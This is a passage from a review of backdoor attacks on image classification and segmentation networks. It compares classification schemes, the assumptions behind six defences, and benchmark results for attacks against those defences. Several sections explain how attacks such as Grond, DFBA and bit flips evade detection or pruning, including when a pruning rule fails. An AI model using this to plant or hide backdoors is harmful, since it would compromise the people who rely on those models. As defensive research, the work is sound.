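Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Pixels* that the fine-grained, object-free and influencer attacks had concentrated on one goal, making objects look like background. The three attacks differ mainly in whether the trigger is at the edge of the image, on the victim or near it, but all three triggers count as patches on the trigger axis.

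Zhang and colleagues distinguish four goals by whether the victim and the target are objects or background. An attack can turn a car into a person, a car into road, road into a car, or sidewalk into road. They separately treat attacks that affect only the individual objects carrying the trigger and attacks that require an extra condition, such as the car being red. On photographs of street scenes, the four basic attacks succeeded between 90.5% and 98.4% of the time on three networks.

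In their experiments, the best trigger depended on the goal. For attacks that made the model label a car as road, moving the trigger from the centre of the car to a random place outside it reduced the success rate from 94.28% to 70.14%. For attacks that made it label the car as a person, the same move lowered the rate by only about three points. One trigger was enough for attacks on objects, but attacks that made the model label sidewalk as road had a success rate of 48.64% with one trigger and 93.15% with five. Changing the trigger's shape made a difference of less than three points.

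The high success rates also depend on the choice of victim class. The network labelled cars as road 94.28% of the time, people 74.98%, motorcycles 40.51% and trains 1.43%. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of classes with similar features and relate success to this similarity, but the victim class evidently matters more, since the network labelled cars as each of eleven background classes, including sky, at least 90% of the time. The attack may rarely have worked on trains because they are uncommon in street photographs, which would give the network few poisoned examples to learn from.

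Some segmentation models have no classes for an attacker to falsify. The Segment Anything Model, for example, outlines whatever object the user points to without naming it. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker three other goals: distorting the outline, erasing it, or adding one where there is no object.

The function S can describe all these goals if y stands for the whole correct output, whether that is one label, a list of boxes or a map of pixels. This would distinguish attacks that the target-task axis groups together. Researchers would still have to state how they count partial successes.

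### Other classification schemes

Other surveys divide attacks differently, and some include distinctions that the four axes omit. Gao and colleagues group attacks by six routes, and treat source-specific attacks and attacks with several triggers as variants that can occur within these groups.

Li and colleagues first separate attacks that poison training images from those that do not. They then sort the poisoning attacks by several properties at once, including whether all triggered images get the same label. Visibility and labelling overlap in their scheme because it divides only invisible attacks into clean-label and dirty-label ones, so a correctly labelled image with an obvious trigger has no clear place in it.

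*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, by Guo, Tondi and Barni, first considers whether the attacker has full or partial control over training, and then considers the labels. It defines a clean-label attack as one in which the legitimate trainer does the labelling. A human may still reject some of those labels, since an honest trainer can be fooled or make mistakes. The overview leaves out federated learning, segmentation and direct edits to weights.

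Kuniyilh and Machacy classify backdoor attacks on contrastive learning along four dimensions: attack stage, trigger type, target domain (such as images or graphs) and objective. They do not include labelling, although some contrastive models learn from images with captions, where a false caption works much like a false label.

The table compares the schemes by applying their definitions to attacks described so far. The review in the fifth row is *Backdoor Attack and Defense on Deep Learning*.

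| Scheme | First division | Attacks it separates | Attacks it merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues (2025) | None; five parallel axes | BadNets and Blend, by trigger type | Inventing and hiding objects |
| Gao and colleagues (2020) | Six routes of attack | Code poisoning and outsourced training | Patches and blends in collected data |
| Li and colleagues (2020) | Whether the attacker poisons training images | One-target and all-to-all attacks | DFBA and bit flips |
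| Guo and co-authors (2022) | Full or partial control of training | WaNet and Blend | WaNet and Input-Aware |
| 2026 review | Whether the trigger varies between images | BadNets and Input-Aware | BadNets and DFBA |
| Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) | None; four parallel dimensions | Central and federated pre-training | True and false captions |

The 2026 review's division is the simplest to apply, but it groups an attacker who uploads patched photographs with one who rewrites a model's weights. Gao and colleagues separate those two attackers, though they group a visible patch with a faint blend if both enter through collected data.

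Classifying attacks along parallel dimensions avoids treating one division as the most important, but the values within a dimension can still overlap. Kuniyilh and Machacy list three objectives: making a later classifier give the wrong answer, controlling where triggered images lie in feature space, and transferring the backdoor to other tasks. BadEncoder, for example, does all three.

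## What each defence assumes about the attack

Most defences test for one kind of trace, such as a group of images with unusual features or a channel with very large weights. Such a defence can work only if the attack leaves that trace and the defender can examine the place where it appears. The six defences below differ in which trace they test for and where it appears.

### Spectral signatures

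The method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rests on the assumption that the poisoned images of a class all stand apart from the clean ones in the same direction in feature space. Training should amplify the trigger's signal, because it predicts the false label, and every poisoned image carries that signal. The procedure is as follows:

- Train a network on the suspect data.
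- For each class, compute the feature vector φ(x) of every training image with that label, and the mean of these vectors, m.
- Find the direction v in which the features vary most around the mean.
- Give each image the score ( (φ(x) − m) · v )².
- Delete the images with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

Suppose a class has 100 images. The first feature is 0 for the 95 clean images and 20 for the five poisoned ones, and the other features hardly vary. The mean of the first feature is 1, and v points along that feature. Clean images score (0 − 1)² = 1, and poisoned images score (20 − 1)² = 361.

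Tran and colleagues prove that some threshold on the score separates the two groups with few errors if

(distance between the groups' means)² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. With σ = 1 and ε = 5%, the means must be about 11 apart. With ε = 0.5%, they must be about 35 apart, because a small group adds little to the overall variance and v may then point somewhere else. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work with smaller gaps.

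In one CIFAR-10 experiment with cars labelled as cats, the poisoned images raised the largest singular value, which measures spread along the direction in which the features vary most, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose from 892 to 1,031. The same analysis of the raw pixels did not find the poisoned images, so the defender needs the features of a network that has already learned the backdoor.

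The defender must also guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the procedure deletes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a guess of 250 on CIFAR-10, it deletes 375 of the 5,000 images in each clean class.

In 2018, Tran and colleagues called spectral signatures a property of "all known backdoor attacks". Later attackers designed poisoned images whose features do not share a common direction. For example, Saha and colleagues report that the method found none of their feature-collision images for most pairs of classes. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses spectral signatures and states the assumption that the features of poisoned images align with one another.

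### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and co-authors published in 2019, examines a finished model and does not need the training data. It rests on the idea that a small patch can turn any image into the target class of a backdoored network, whereas other classes require a much larger change. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest patch that has this effect. In the notation for patches, with mask m and pattern p, the search amounts to

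minimise over m and p: average of ℓ( f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t ) + λ × (size of m),

where x runs over some clean images and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. As Xu and Koffas describe the method, a model counts as backdoored if the patch for one class is an outlier, much smaller than the others.

Suppose the ten masks for a CIFAR-10 network cover 9, 86, 93, 95, 99, 101, 104, 107, 110 and 113 pixels. A standard outlier test compares each value's distance from the median with the median of those distances. Here the median is 100 and the median distance is 7. The smallest mask is 91 pixels from the median, which is 13 times the median distance, and no other mask is more than twice the median distance away. The defender would suspect the class with the 9-pixel mask.

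Defences such as Neural Cleanse assume that the trigger is small and the same for every image. An Input-Aware trigger, which varies from image to image, violates this assumption. Sources disagree about how well these defences handle blended triggers. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites reports that large triggers such as the Hello Kitty cartoon evade Neural Cleanse, but Xu and Koffas list the blended attack among those that such methods handle well.

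The outlier test also requires most classes to be clean. If an attacker gives every class its own small trigger, all ten masks are small and none stands out. Gao and colleagues cite a limit of 36.9% of classes backdoored on PubFig, the celebrity dataset. A source-specific trigger causes a different problem, because the search looks for a patch that works on images of every class, while the attacker's patch works only on images from certain source classes.

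Finally, the search must be able to reach the trigger through small improvements. In DFBA, the first edited neuron stays inactive until the pixels almost match the trigger, so the search probably has no signal to guide it.

### STRIP

STRIP tests each incoming image while the model is in use. The defender blends the image with many others and feeds the blends to the model. For a clean picture of an 8, the predictions vary with the digit laid over it. If the 8 carries a trigger for the class "7", the prediction should stay "7" whatever the overlay.

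Gao and colleagues measure this with entropy. If p_nc is the probability that the model gives class c for blend n, and there are N blends, then

H(x) = −(1/N) × sum over all n and c of p_nc × log₂ p_nc.

A blend with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 contributes an entropy of 1.49, while one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 contributes 0.08. The defender treats the image as triggered if H(x) is below a threshold set using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If their entropies are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27 wrongly rejects 1% of clean images.

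The formula does not quite match the explanation, because it averages the model's uncertainty about each blend and does not measure whether the predictions differ between blends. If a model confidently classified four blends as "5", "3", "0" and "7", the entropy would be close to zero, as it is for a triggered image. The method therefore also relies on blending to make the model unsure about clean images.

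STRIP assumes that a trigger will determine the model's prediction whatever image is laid over it. The trigger does not have to be small or visible. STRIP separated clean from triggered images even when the trigger was a Hello Kitty cartoon covering the whole picture at 70% transparency. Source-specific triggers, which work only on images from certain classes, do not fit the assumption. Gao and colleagues trained a network whose trigger worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender without any triggered images could not have known where to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues excluded such attacks from the method's scope.

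The overlay can also damage the trigger. According to *MISA* (2021), images with a trigger in the main part of the picture can have higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of what STRIP requires. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) built its backdoor into the network's design instead of its weights, and STRIP flagged none of its triggered images. That test used only 20 images from one class.

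### Pruning sensitive channels

The pruning method of Zheng and colleagues assumes that a few channels with an unusually high Lipschitz bound carry the backdoor, and deletes them. All channels in a layer share the part of the bound that comes from earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. A channel counts as an outlier if its weight norm ‖w_k‖ exceeds the layer's mean by more than u standard deviations, a cutoff of the same form as in Grond's training procedure. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny-ImageNet. The method needs no images and took 2.87 seconds for a ResNet-18 on a CPU.

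The rule fails if too many channels stand out. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which 95 have a weight norm of 1 and five carry the backdoor with a norm of 4. The mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation 0.65, so the limit is 3.11 and the rule removes all five. If 20 channels carry the backdoor with the same norm, the mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation 1.2. The limit rises to 5.2, so the rule removes none of them.

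Larger weights would not change this, because they raise the limit too. When all the clean channels have one norm and all the backdoor channels a higher one, the rule works only if the backdoor channels make up less than

1 / (1 + u²)

of the layer, which is 10% for u = 3 and about 4% for u = 5. Real channels vary more, but the example shows how an attacker can defeat the rule by spreading the backdoor widely. Grond, which levels out prominent channels during training, attacks the assumption more directly.

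The defender must also choose u. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the range of u that removed the backdoor without damaging clean accuracy was narrowest for the label-consistent attack. They suggest that its channels stood out less than those of other attacks.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

A defender who has the data and runs the training can try to stop the network from learning the backdoor. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, each at a 10% poisoning rate. In every case, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell more slowly for the other three, which included feature collision.

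Their method uses this difference in two stages. In the first, the network trains on

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, with γ = 0.5,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss for an image. Above 0.5, training reduces the loss as usual. Below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Since ℓ = −log p, the limit corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the image's label. Clean images should stay near the limit, while the loss on poisoned images falls too fast for the correction to hold it there. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

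In the second stage, the network minimises

(average loss on the other images) − (average loss on the isolated images),

so it learns from most of the data while unlearning the link between trigger and label. The isolated images can be a small sample of the poisoned ones, because they all teach the same link.

Li and colleagues assume a poisoning rate well above 1%, but some attacks need far less. Their defence isolates 1% of the training images, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, 5,000 images are poisoned, so all 500 isolated images could be poisoned. At a rate of 0.1%, only 50 are poisoned, so at least 450 of the isolated images must be clean, and the second stage would train the network to misclassify them.

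They also assume that the backdoor has one target class. In an all-to-all attack, the isolated images would not all teach the same link.

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily prevent a model from learning the backdoor quickly, because a trigger that is difficult to learn makes a weak backdoor. In their experiments, the stronger attacks were learned faster. This pattern may not hold for attacks they didn't test, and an attacker may accept a somewhat weaker backdoor to escape the defence.

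### Signed checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's parameters. To sign it, the builder computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and encodes it with a secret key. The user computes the hash of the file she received and accepts the file only if

verify(public key, hash(file), signature) = true.

Changing a single bit of the file changes its hash, so the check would fail just as it would for an entirely different model.

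The signature identifies the model file but does not show how the model behaves. Abbasi and colleagues note that signature checks do not detect a backdoor inserted by an authorised builder. The checks also would not help if an honest builder had trained on poisoned data. A check at loading time also misses bits that an attacker flips in memory afterwards.

### What the defender needs

| Defence | When it runs | What the defender needs |
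|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Between two training runs | Training images and labels, control of training, a limit on the number of poisoned images |
| Neural Cleanse | After delivery | Model parameters, some clean images |
| STRIP | During use | Output probabilities, some clean images |
| Channel pruning | After delivery | Model parameters |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | During training | Training images and labels, full control of training |
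| Signing | At delivery or loading | Model file, signature, the builder's public key |

An attack's classification does not show what the defender has access to. One user may train a BadNets model on poisoned data while another downloads an identical model. Only the first can apply spectral signatures, which requires the training data, even though the two attacks have the same values on every axis.

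Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences work after training and 33% during it. Few defences clean the data before training or combine stages. Most researchers therefore assume the defender receives a model that may already contain a backdoor.

### The assumptions side by side

The next table shows whether each defence's assumption holds for each of ten attacks. It lists specific attacks because an axis value alone is often not enough to tell. The second column gives the axis value that each attack illustrates. "Mixed" means the evidence conflicts or depends on the set-up. "No access" means the attacker controls training, which normally leaves the defender without the poisoned data. "Untested" means neither the defence's own experiments nor its logic shows whether the assumption holds.

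| Attack | Axis value | Spectral signatures | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | Channel pruning | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, through data | Patch, dirty-label | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Blended cartoon | Blended | Mixed | Mixed | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Hats pasted on cats | Semantic | Untested | Fails | Untested | Untested | Untested | Fails |
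| WaNet | Transformation | No access | Fails | Untested | Mixed | No access | Fails |
| Label-consistent | Clean-label | Holds | Holds | Untested | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Hidden Trigger | Clean-label, feature collision | Fails | Fails | Fails | Untested | Untested | Fails |
| Input-Aware | Instance-specific | No access | Fails | Fails | Holds | No access | Fails |
| Grond | Distributed | No access | Fails | Untested | Fails | No access | Fails |
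| DFBA, edited after signing | Parameter modification, in the file | Fails | Mixed | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Bit flips | Parameter modification, in memory | Fails | Fails | Untested | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Holds" does not guarantee that the defence works, because a footprint can be present but too faint to detect. The bit-flip entries assume that the defender inspects the stored file, which the attack leaves unchanged.

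The label-consistent and Hidden Trigger attacks fall in the same labelling category, but spectral signatures suit only the label-consistent attack. Neural Cleanse and STRIP fail on Hidden Trigger because its trigger works only on one source class, which has nothing to do with labelling. The attacks in the last two rows differ only in where the attacker changes the parameters, but signing detects only one of them.

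A defence's assumption can be true even when the user lacks the access needed to use it. Li and colleagues included an image-dependent trigger in their training experiments by supplying finished poisoned images. The network learned the trigger quickly, as the defence assumes, but a user who receives a model from the attacker cannot make use of this.

Many cells in the table are untested because researchers have concentrated on a few kinds of attack. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defence papers used only dirty-label attacks and that most evaluations used simple visible patches. A new defence can therefore succeed in many tests that all belong to the first row of the table.

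### Defences sorted on the attack axes

Abbasi and colleagues sort defences on the same five axes as attacks, so one defence often appears under several headings. The spectral signatures defence appears under eight, three of them within representation. The table shows where their survey places four of the defences.

| Defence | Injection stage | Trigger type | Labelling | Representation | Target task |
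|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Cleaning the data before training | Blended or invisible | Dirty-label | Activation inspection; encoder scanning; detection across layers | Classification; detection |
| Neural Cleanse | Inspection after training | Patch | None | Activation inspection | Classification; detection |
| STRIP | Filtering at test time | Transformation | None | None | Classification; detection |
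| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Changes to training | Blended or invisible | Clean-label | None | Classification |

A defence can reasonably appear in several places if its assumption involves several properties of an attack. But the headings for defences do not always match the values for attacks.

The injection axis groups attacks by where the attacker intervenes, but defences by when the defender acts. STRIP, for instance, filters inputs at test time, but it is not specific to injection at inference because it looks for triggers regardless of how the backdoor got into the model. Signing addresses a particular injection route, yet it appears under representation.

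The trigger axis has a similar mismatch. STRIP is classed as "transformation-aware" because it transforms the incoming image. Someone looking for a defence against WaNet's warping trigger would find STRIP in that category, although nothing in its design makes it suitable for warps.

The scheme is more useful as an index of methods than as a guide to choosing a defence. To choose one, a reader would have to check its assumptions and access requirements together. A defence that suits an attack's trigger type may still fail because of the attack's labelling or goal, or because the defender lacks data.

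### Triggers that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can detect backdoors without some assumption about the data or the attack. Many defences treat poisoned images as outliers, an approach borrowed from robust statistics. The guarantees in that field depend on knowing something about how the clean data are distributed, and nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

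In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A training set could also contain cats in hats without any attacker.

Their other example is a natural trigger, which behaves like a planted one although nobody has tampered with the model. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a normally trained network classify the picture as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had the same effect on CIFAR-10 networks.

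Two identical training sets may contain many pictures of cats in hats, in one because photographers happened to take them and in the other because an attacker added them. Any procedure that examines only the data must classify both sets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim with examples but do not prove it. It applies fully only to attackers who can make their images look natural, and the paper describes its own hats as only "somewhat" realistic. A yellow square in the same place on 500 unrelated pictures is much harder to explain as a coincidence, but calling it suspicious still assumes something about what natural photographs contain.

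The following types of defence each make an assumption about the attack or the data. Spectral signatures assume that poisoned features differ clearly from clean ones, and Neural Cleanse assumes a certain kind of trigger. Another group assumes that poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones, which clean-label attacks can violate. Certified defences, which guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed, assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, but many useful features occur in only a few images.

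Khaddaj and colleagues choose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature when exactly k other such images are in the training set. The output is a margin, which is high when the model favours the image's label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more image:

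s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If p training images carry the trigger and each trial network trains on a random share α of the dataset, the assumption is

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature that occurs in p images. Suppose the margin on triggered images rises from −5 with no poisoned images in training to +5 with 500. Each poisoned image then adds 0.02 on average. If a natural feature had a larger effect, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

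A successful backdoor guarantees a steep rise somewhere between 0 and p, but not necessarily at αp, where the method measures it. In one of the eight settings tested, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and α = 0.5, each network trained on about 1,250 poisoned images. These were enough for it to learn the backdoor fully, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was almost zero. A random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time. With α = 0.3, this rose to 99.3%. In the other seven settings it was at least 97%, so the assumption fitted the tested attacks once α was suitable.

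Testing the method took a lot of computation because the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each setting. A more basic limit is that the method can remove a backdoor without establishing that there was one. Every dataset has a strongest feature, even a clean one, and the method deletes the highest-scoring images (usually 10% of the total) either way.

In what looks like a reply, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim that they can provably detect effective poisoning. The two positions are compatible if detection depends on what counts as an effective attack. Khaddaj and colleagues also prove that their method finds the poisoned images if their assumptions hold.

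A semantic trigger with correct labels is the hardest case for a defence meant to cover every combination of axis values, because the poisoned dataset may be indistinguishable from a natural one. Examining the data more closely would not help, so the defender would need outside information, such as a record of where each image came from or a trusted collection in which cats rarely wear hats.

Combining defences, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend, covers more of the table but does not remove this limit. It also adds false alarms. Six independent tests that each wrongly flag 1% of clean cases would together flag about 6%.

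A defender could instead try to remove every small pattern that controls the model's answer, whether or not an attacker planted it. If a tennis ball overrides the rest of the picture, that is a fault for the model's users either way. But the model also has to recognise tennis balls, often when they fill only a small part of the image, so removing that response completely would make the model worse at its ordinary task.

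## Tests of attacks against defences

Several groups have run many attacks against many defences. Their results only partly fit the prediction that the same defences will stop all attacks with the same coordinates.

### BackdoorBench and the poisoning rate

*BackdoorBench* aims to replace scattered comparisons with one common test. The January 2024 version tests 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates, on four networks and four datasets. It reports results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

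At a 5% poisoning rate on a variant of ResNet-18, most defences removed most backdoors without much loss of clean accuracy. But the images were at most 64 pixels wide, and one defence, ANP, already did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes, than on the other three datasets, where it did well. ANP prunes channels that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights.

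The benchmark also showed that poisoning more images can make a backdoor easier to remove. Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that networks learn poisoned images fastest, and on CIFAR-10 it isolates 500 training images to unlearn. For the label-consistent attack, all 500 were poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate, but none were at 5%, so the assumption failed at the lower rate and the defence had nothing useful to unlearn.

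Fine-tuning on clean images sometimes showed a similar pattern. At a 5% rate, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network more and further weakened the backdoor.

### Thirteen attacks on CIFAR-10

In 2025, Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks and their own attack, Grond, against 17 defences. They tested all 13 attacks against only nine of the defences, those that try to remove a backdoor from a finished model. They tested the five methods for detecting backdoored models only against Grond.

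The table shows attack success rates after six of the nine removal methods, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 5%, except for DFBA, which poisons no images. Apart from channel pruning and plain fine-tuning, the methods work as follows:

- Fine-pruning removes channels that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the network.
- FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights.
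- I-BAU looks for small image changes that mislead the network and trains it to ignore them.
- BTI-DBF(U) reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

| Attack | Fine-pruning | Channel pruning | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | I-BAU | BTI-DBF(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.71% | 49.02% | 43.96% | 2.84% | 76.02% | 13.12% |
| Blend | 99.99% | 0.54% | 99.61% | 1.73% | 8.84% | 100% |
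| WaNet | 4.60% | 2.12% | 0.99% | 1.03% | 0.81% | 4.89% |
| Input-Aware | 1.22% | 0.74% | 2.16% | 2.87% | 15.68% | 1.59% |
| AdvDoor | 98.69% | 6.13% | 68.68% | 1.23% | 16.99% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 18.89% | 1.89% | 3.40% | 1.00% | 6.46% | 2.73% |
| Label-consistent | 93.57% | 0.38% | 88.52% | 1.91% | 5.11% | 4.37% |
| Narcissus | 96.54% | 97.82% | 92.91% | 23.98% | 51.74% | 98.11% |
| Adap-Blend | 95.50% | 99.62% | 98.73% | 22.40% | 37.31% | 7.09% |
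| SSDT | 0.80% | 1.20% | 0.70% | 0.60% | 3.10% | 1.40% |
| DFST | 93.84% | 3.53% | 2.07% | 0.00% | 19.11% | 22.34% |
| DFBA | 0.03% | 9.57% | 10.10% | 5.24% | 100% | 100% |
| Grond | 99.73% | 87.89% | 94.28% | 80.07% | 93.92% | 99.00% |

AdvDoor uses one computed pattern as the trigger for all images and gives the poisoned images false labels. SSDT uses a different trigger for each image, and its triggers work only on images from chosen source classes.

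WaNet, BppAttack and DFST have the same values on all four axes in the earlier table of ten attacks. Plain fine-tuning and channel pruning removed all three backdoors, as their shared classification would suggest. Fine-pruning, however, left WaNet with a success rate of 4.60% and DFST with 93.84%.

BadNets and Blend differ only in trigger type, but neither is consistently harder to remove. Blend did better against fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and BTI-DBF(U), while BadNets did better against channel pruning and I-BAU. Which trigger seems more dangerous therefore depends on the defence tested.

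### What the defences' assumptions predicted

The defences' assumptions explain DFBA's extreme results. This attack edits a path of channels that stays inactive on clean images, and fine-pruning removes such channels. I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U) have to search for something that activates the backdoor, and DFBA probably gives them as little information as it gives Neural Cleanse. DFBA's designers reported that it got past six defences, but in the tests by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, six of the nine removal methods cut its success rate to about 10% or less.

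The assumption behind channel pruning gives a definite prediction for six of the 13 attacks, and five of those predictions were right. Pruning removed the Blend, label-consistent, Input-Aware and DFBA backdoors but failed on Grond, which was designed to resist it. The wrong prediction was for BadNets, the simplest attack, where pruning left the backdoor working about half the time and lowered clean accuracy from 93.13% to 88.99%. Given that drop in accuracy, pruning must have removed some channels that the ordinary task needed.

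Neural Cleanse is designed to find small triggers, so it should fail on Grond's faint full-image pattern. It mostly failed, flagging only five of 20 networks backdoored with Grond at a 5% poisoning rate and one of 20 at 0.5%.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues attribute the weakness of WaNet and BppAttack to inconspicuous triggers producing clearly separated features. Later measurements by Tajalli and colleagues do not support this for WaNet, whose features on CIFAR-10 were less clearly separated (silhouette score 0.382) than those of BadNets (0.507). The trigger-activated change (TAC), which measures how strongly the trigger changes a channel's output, fits the results better. Of the nine attacks that both studies tested on CIFAR-10, DFBA, WaNet and BppAttack had the highest TAC values and were the only three whose success rates fine-pruning reduced below 20%. The other six stayed above 70%.

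This match is suggestive, but it involves one of 16 measures, chosen after the results were known, and networks from separate training runs. It also does not hold for I-BAU, since DFBA has by far the highest TAC and kept its full success rate.

Tajalli and colleagues looked for such links more systematically, testing ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. After controlling for the dataset and each attack's success rate before the defence, they found that defences that reconstruct triggers were most closely associated with image measures, detectors of poisoned samples with feature measures, and pruning and repair methods with parameter measures. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences. A defender can therefore probably learn more by measuring the relevant changes to images, features or parameters than by looking up how the attack is classified, but often lacks the trigger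 or poisoned images needed to measure them.

### How fair is the comparison with Grond?

On CIFAR-10 at a 5% rate, Grond kept a success rate of at least 80% against all nine removal methods. FT-SAM alone brought each of the 12 other attacks below 24%. However, Xu, Koffas and colleagues developed Grond themselves, and some of their choices in the comparison favoured it.

In Grond, the attacker controls training, while several rival attacks use only poisoned data. Narcissus, the strongest rival on average, also ran below its intended strength. Its designers triple the trigger's intensity at test time, but in this comparison the trigger had the same limit of 16 brightness levels in training and testing.

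Grond's advantage also depends on the victim's network. FT-SAM cut the attack's success rate to 16.91% on DenseNet121, a different convolutional design, but three fine-tuning methods left it at 85% or more on each of several large transformers.

### Changing one axis at a time

Some of the same experiments allow much better comparisons than the main table because they change one feature of an attack. AdvDoor had the same trigger and target class as Grond. Xu, Koffas and colleagues also ran a version of Grond with false labels. This version differs from AdvDoor mainly in the training step that spreads the backdoor over more channels.

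At a 5% poisoning rate, spreading the backdoor raised the attack's success rate after channel pruning from 6.13% to 100%. FT-SAM reduced the success rate to about 1% or less, with or without this step.

The ordinary version of Grond gives the poisoned images their true labels and keeps the training step. The next table compares the two versions.

| Poisoning rate | Labels | No defence | Channel pruning | FT-SAM |
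|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | True | 98.04% | 87.89% | 80.07% |
| 5% | False | 100% | 100% | 0.00% |
| 1% | True | 93.51% | 87.56% | 79.17% |
| 1% | False | 100% | 40.83% | 46.97% |
| 0.5% | True | 92.91% | 86.82% | 76.92% |
| 0.5% | False | 100% | 97.03% | 99.04% |

The results only partly support the conclusion of Xu, Koffas and colleagues that false labels make Grond less robust. The version with false labels did worse against FT-SAM at the two higher poisoning rates, but better against both defences at 0.5%. Labelling therefore affects robustness, but the direction of the effect depends on the poisoning rate and the defence. The results also differ so much between neighbouring rates that repeating the tests with other random seeds might change some of them.

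They also replaced the computed trigger pattern with a tiny picture of a car. With true labels and "airplane" as the target, this attack succeeded 93.50% of the time after channel pruning but only 31.37% after FT-SAM. The target class also changed, so comparing these results with those for the computed pattern does not fully isolate the effect of the trigger.

### The 2025 review of defence testing

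For their November 2025 review of 183 papers on defences, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments. These used five attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus), three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%.

On MNIST, the choice of attack between BadNets, Blend and WaNet made little difference. Two defences, NAD and PDB, cut the success rates of all three to about 10% to 18% with little loss of clean accuracy. NAD fine-tunes the network using a cleaner copy as a guide, and PDB plants a harmless backdoor that overrides the attacker's.

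On CIFAR-100, results depended much more on the trigger. NAD and PDB reduced the success rates of localised and additive triggers to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was harder to stop, and two defences suppressed it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. The best compromise was Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part. It left a success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. One clustering method failed even on BadNets, an easy case, leaving it with a success rate of 93.8%.

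These results cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of the labels, because Narcissus was the only clean-label attack of the five. Some attacks were also weak even without a defence. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, Blend had an average success rate of 51.24% and WaNet 47.87%, so a rate of 50% after a defence might mean that the defence had no effect.

Most defences failed on ImageNet-1K. The next table gives averages over the attacks and networks at a 5% poisoning rate. Metasift is meant to pick out a clean subset of the training data, and BadExpert is meant to detect triggered images while the model is in use.

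| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |
| BadExpert | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
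| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

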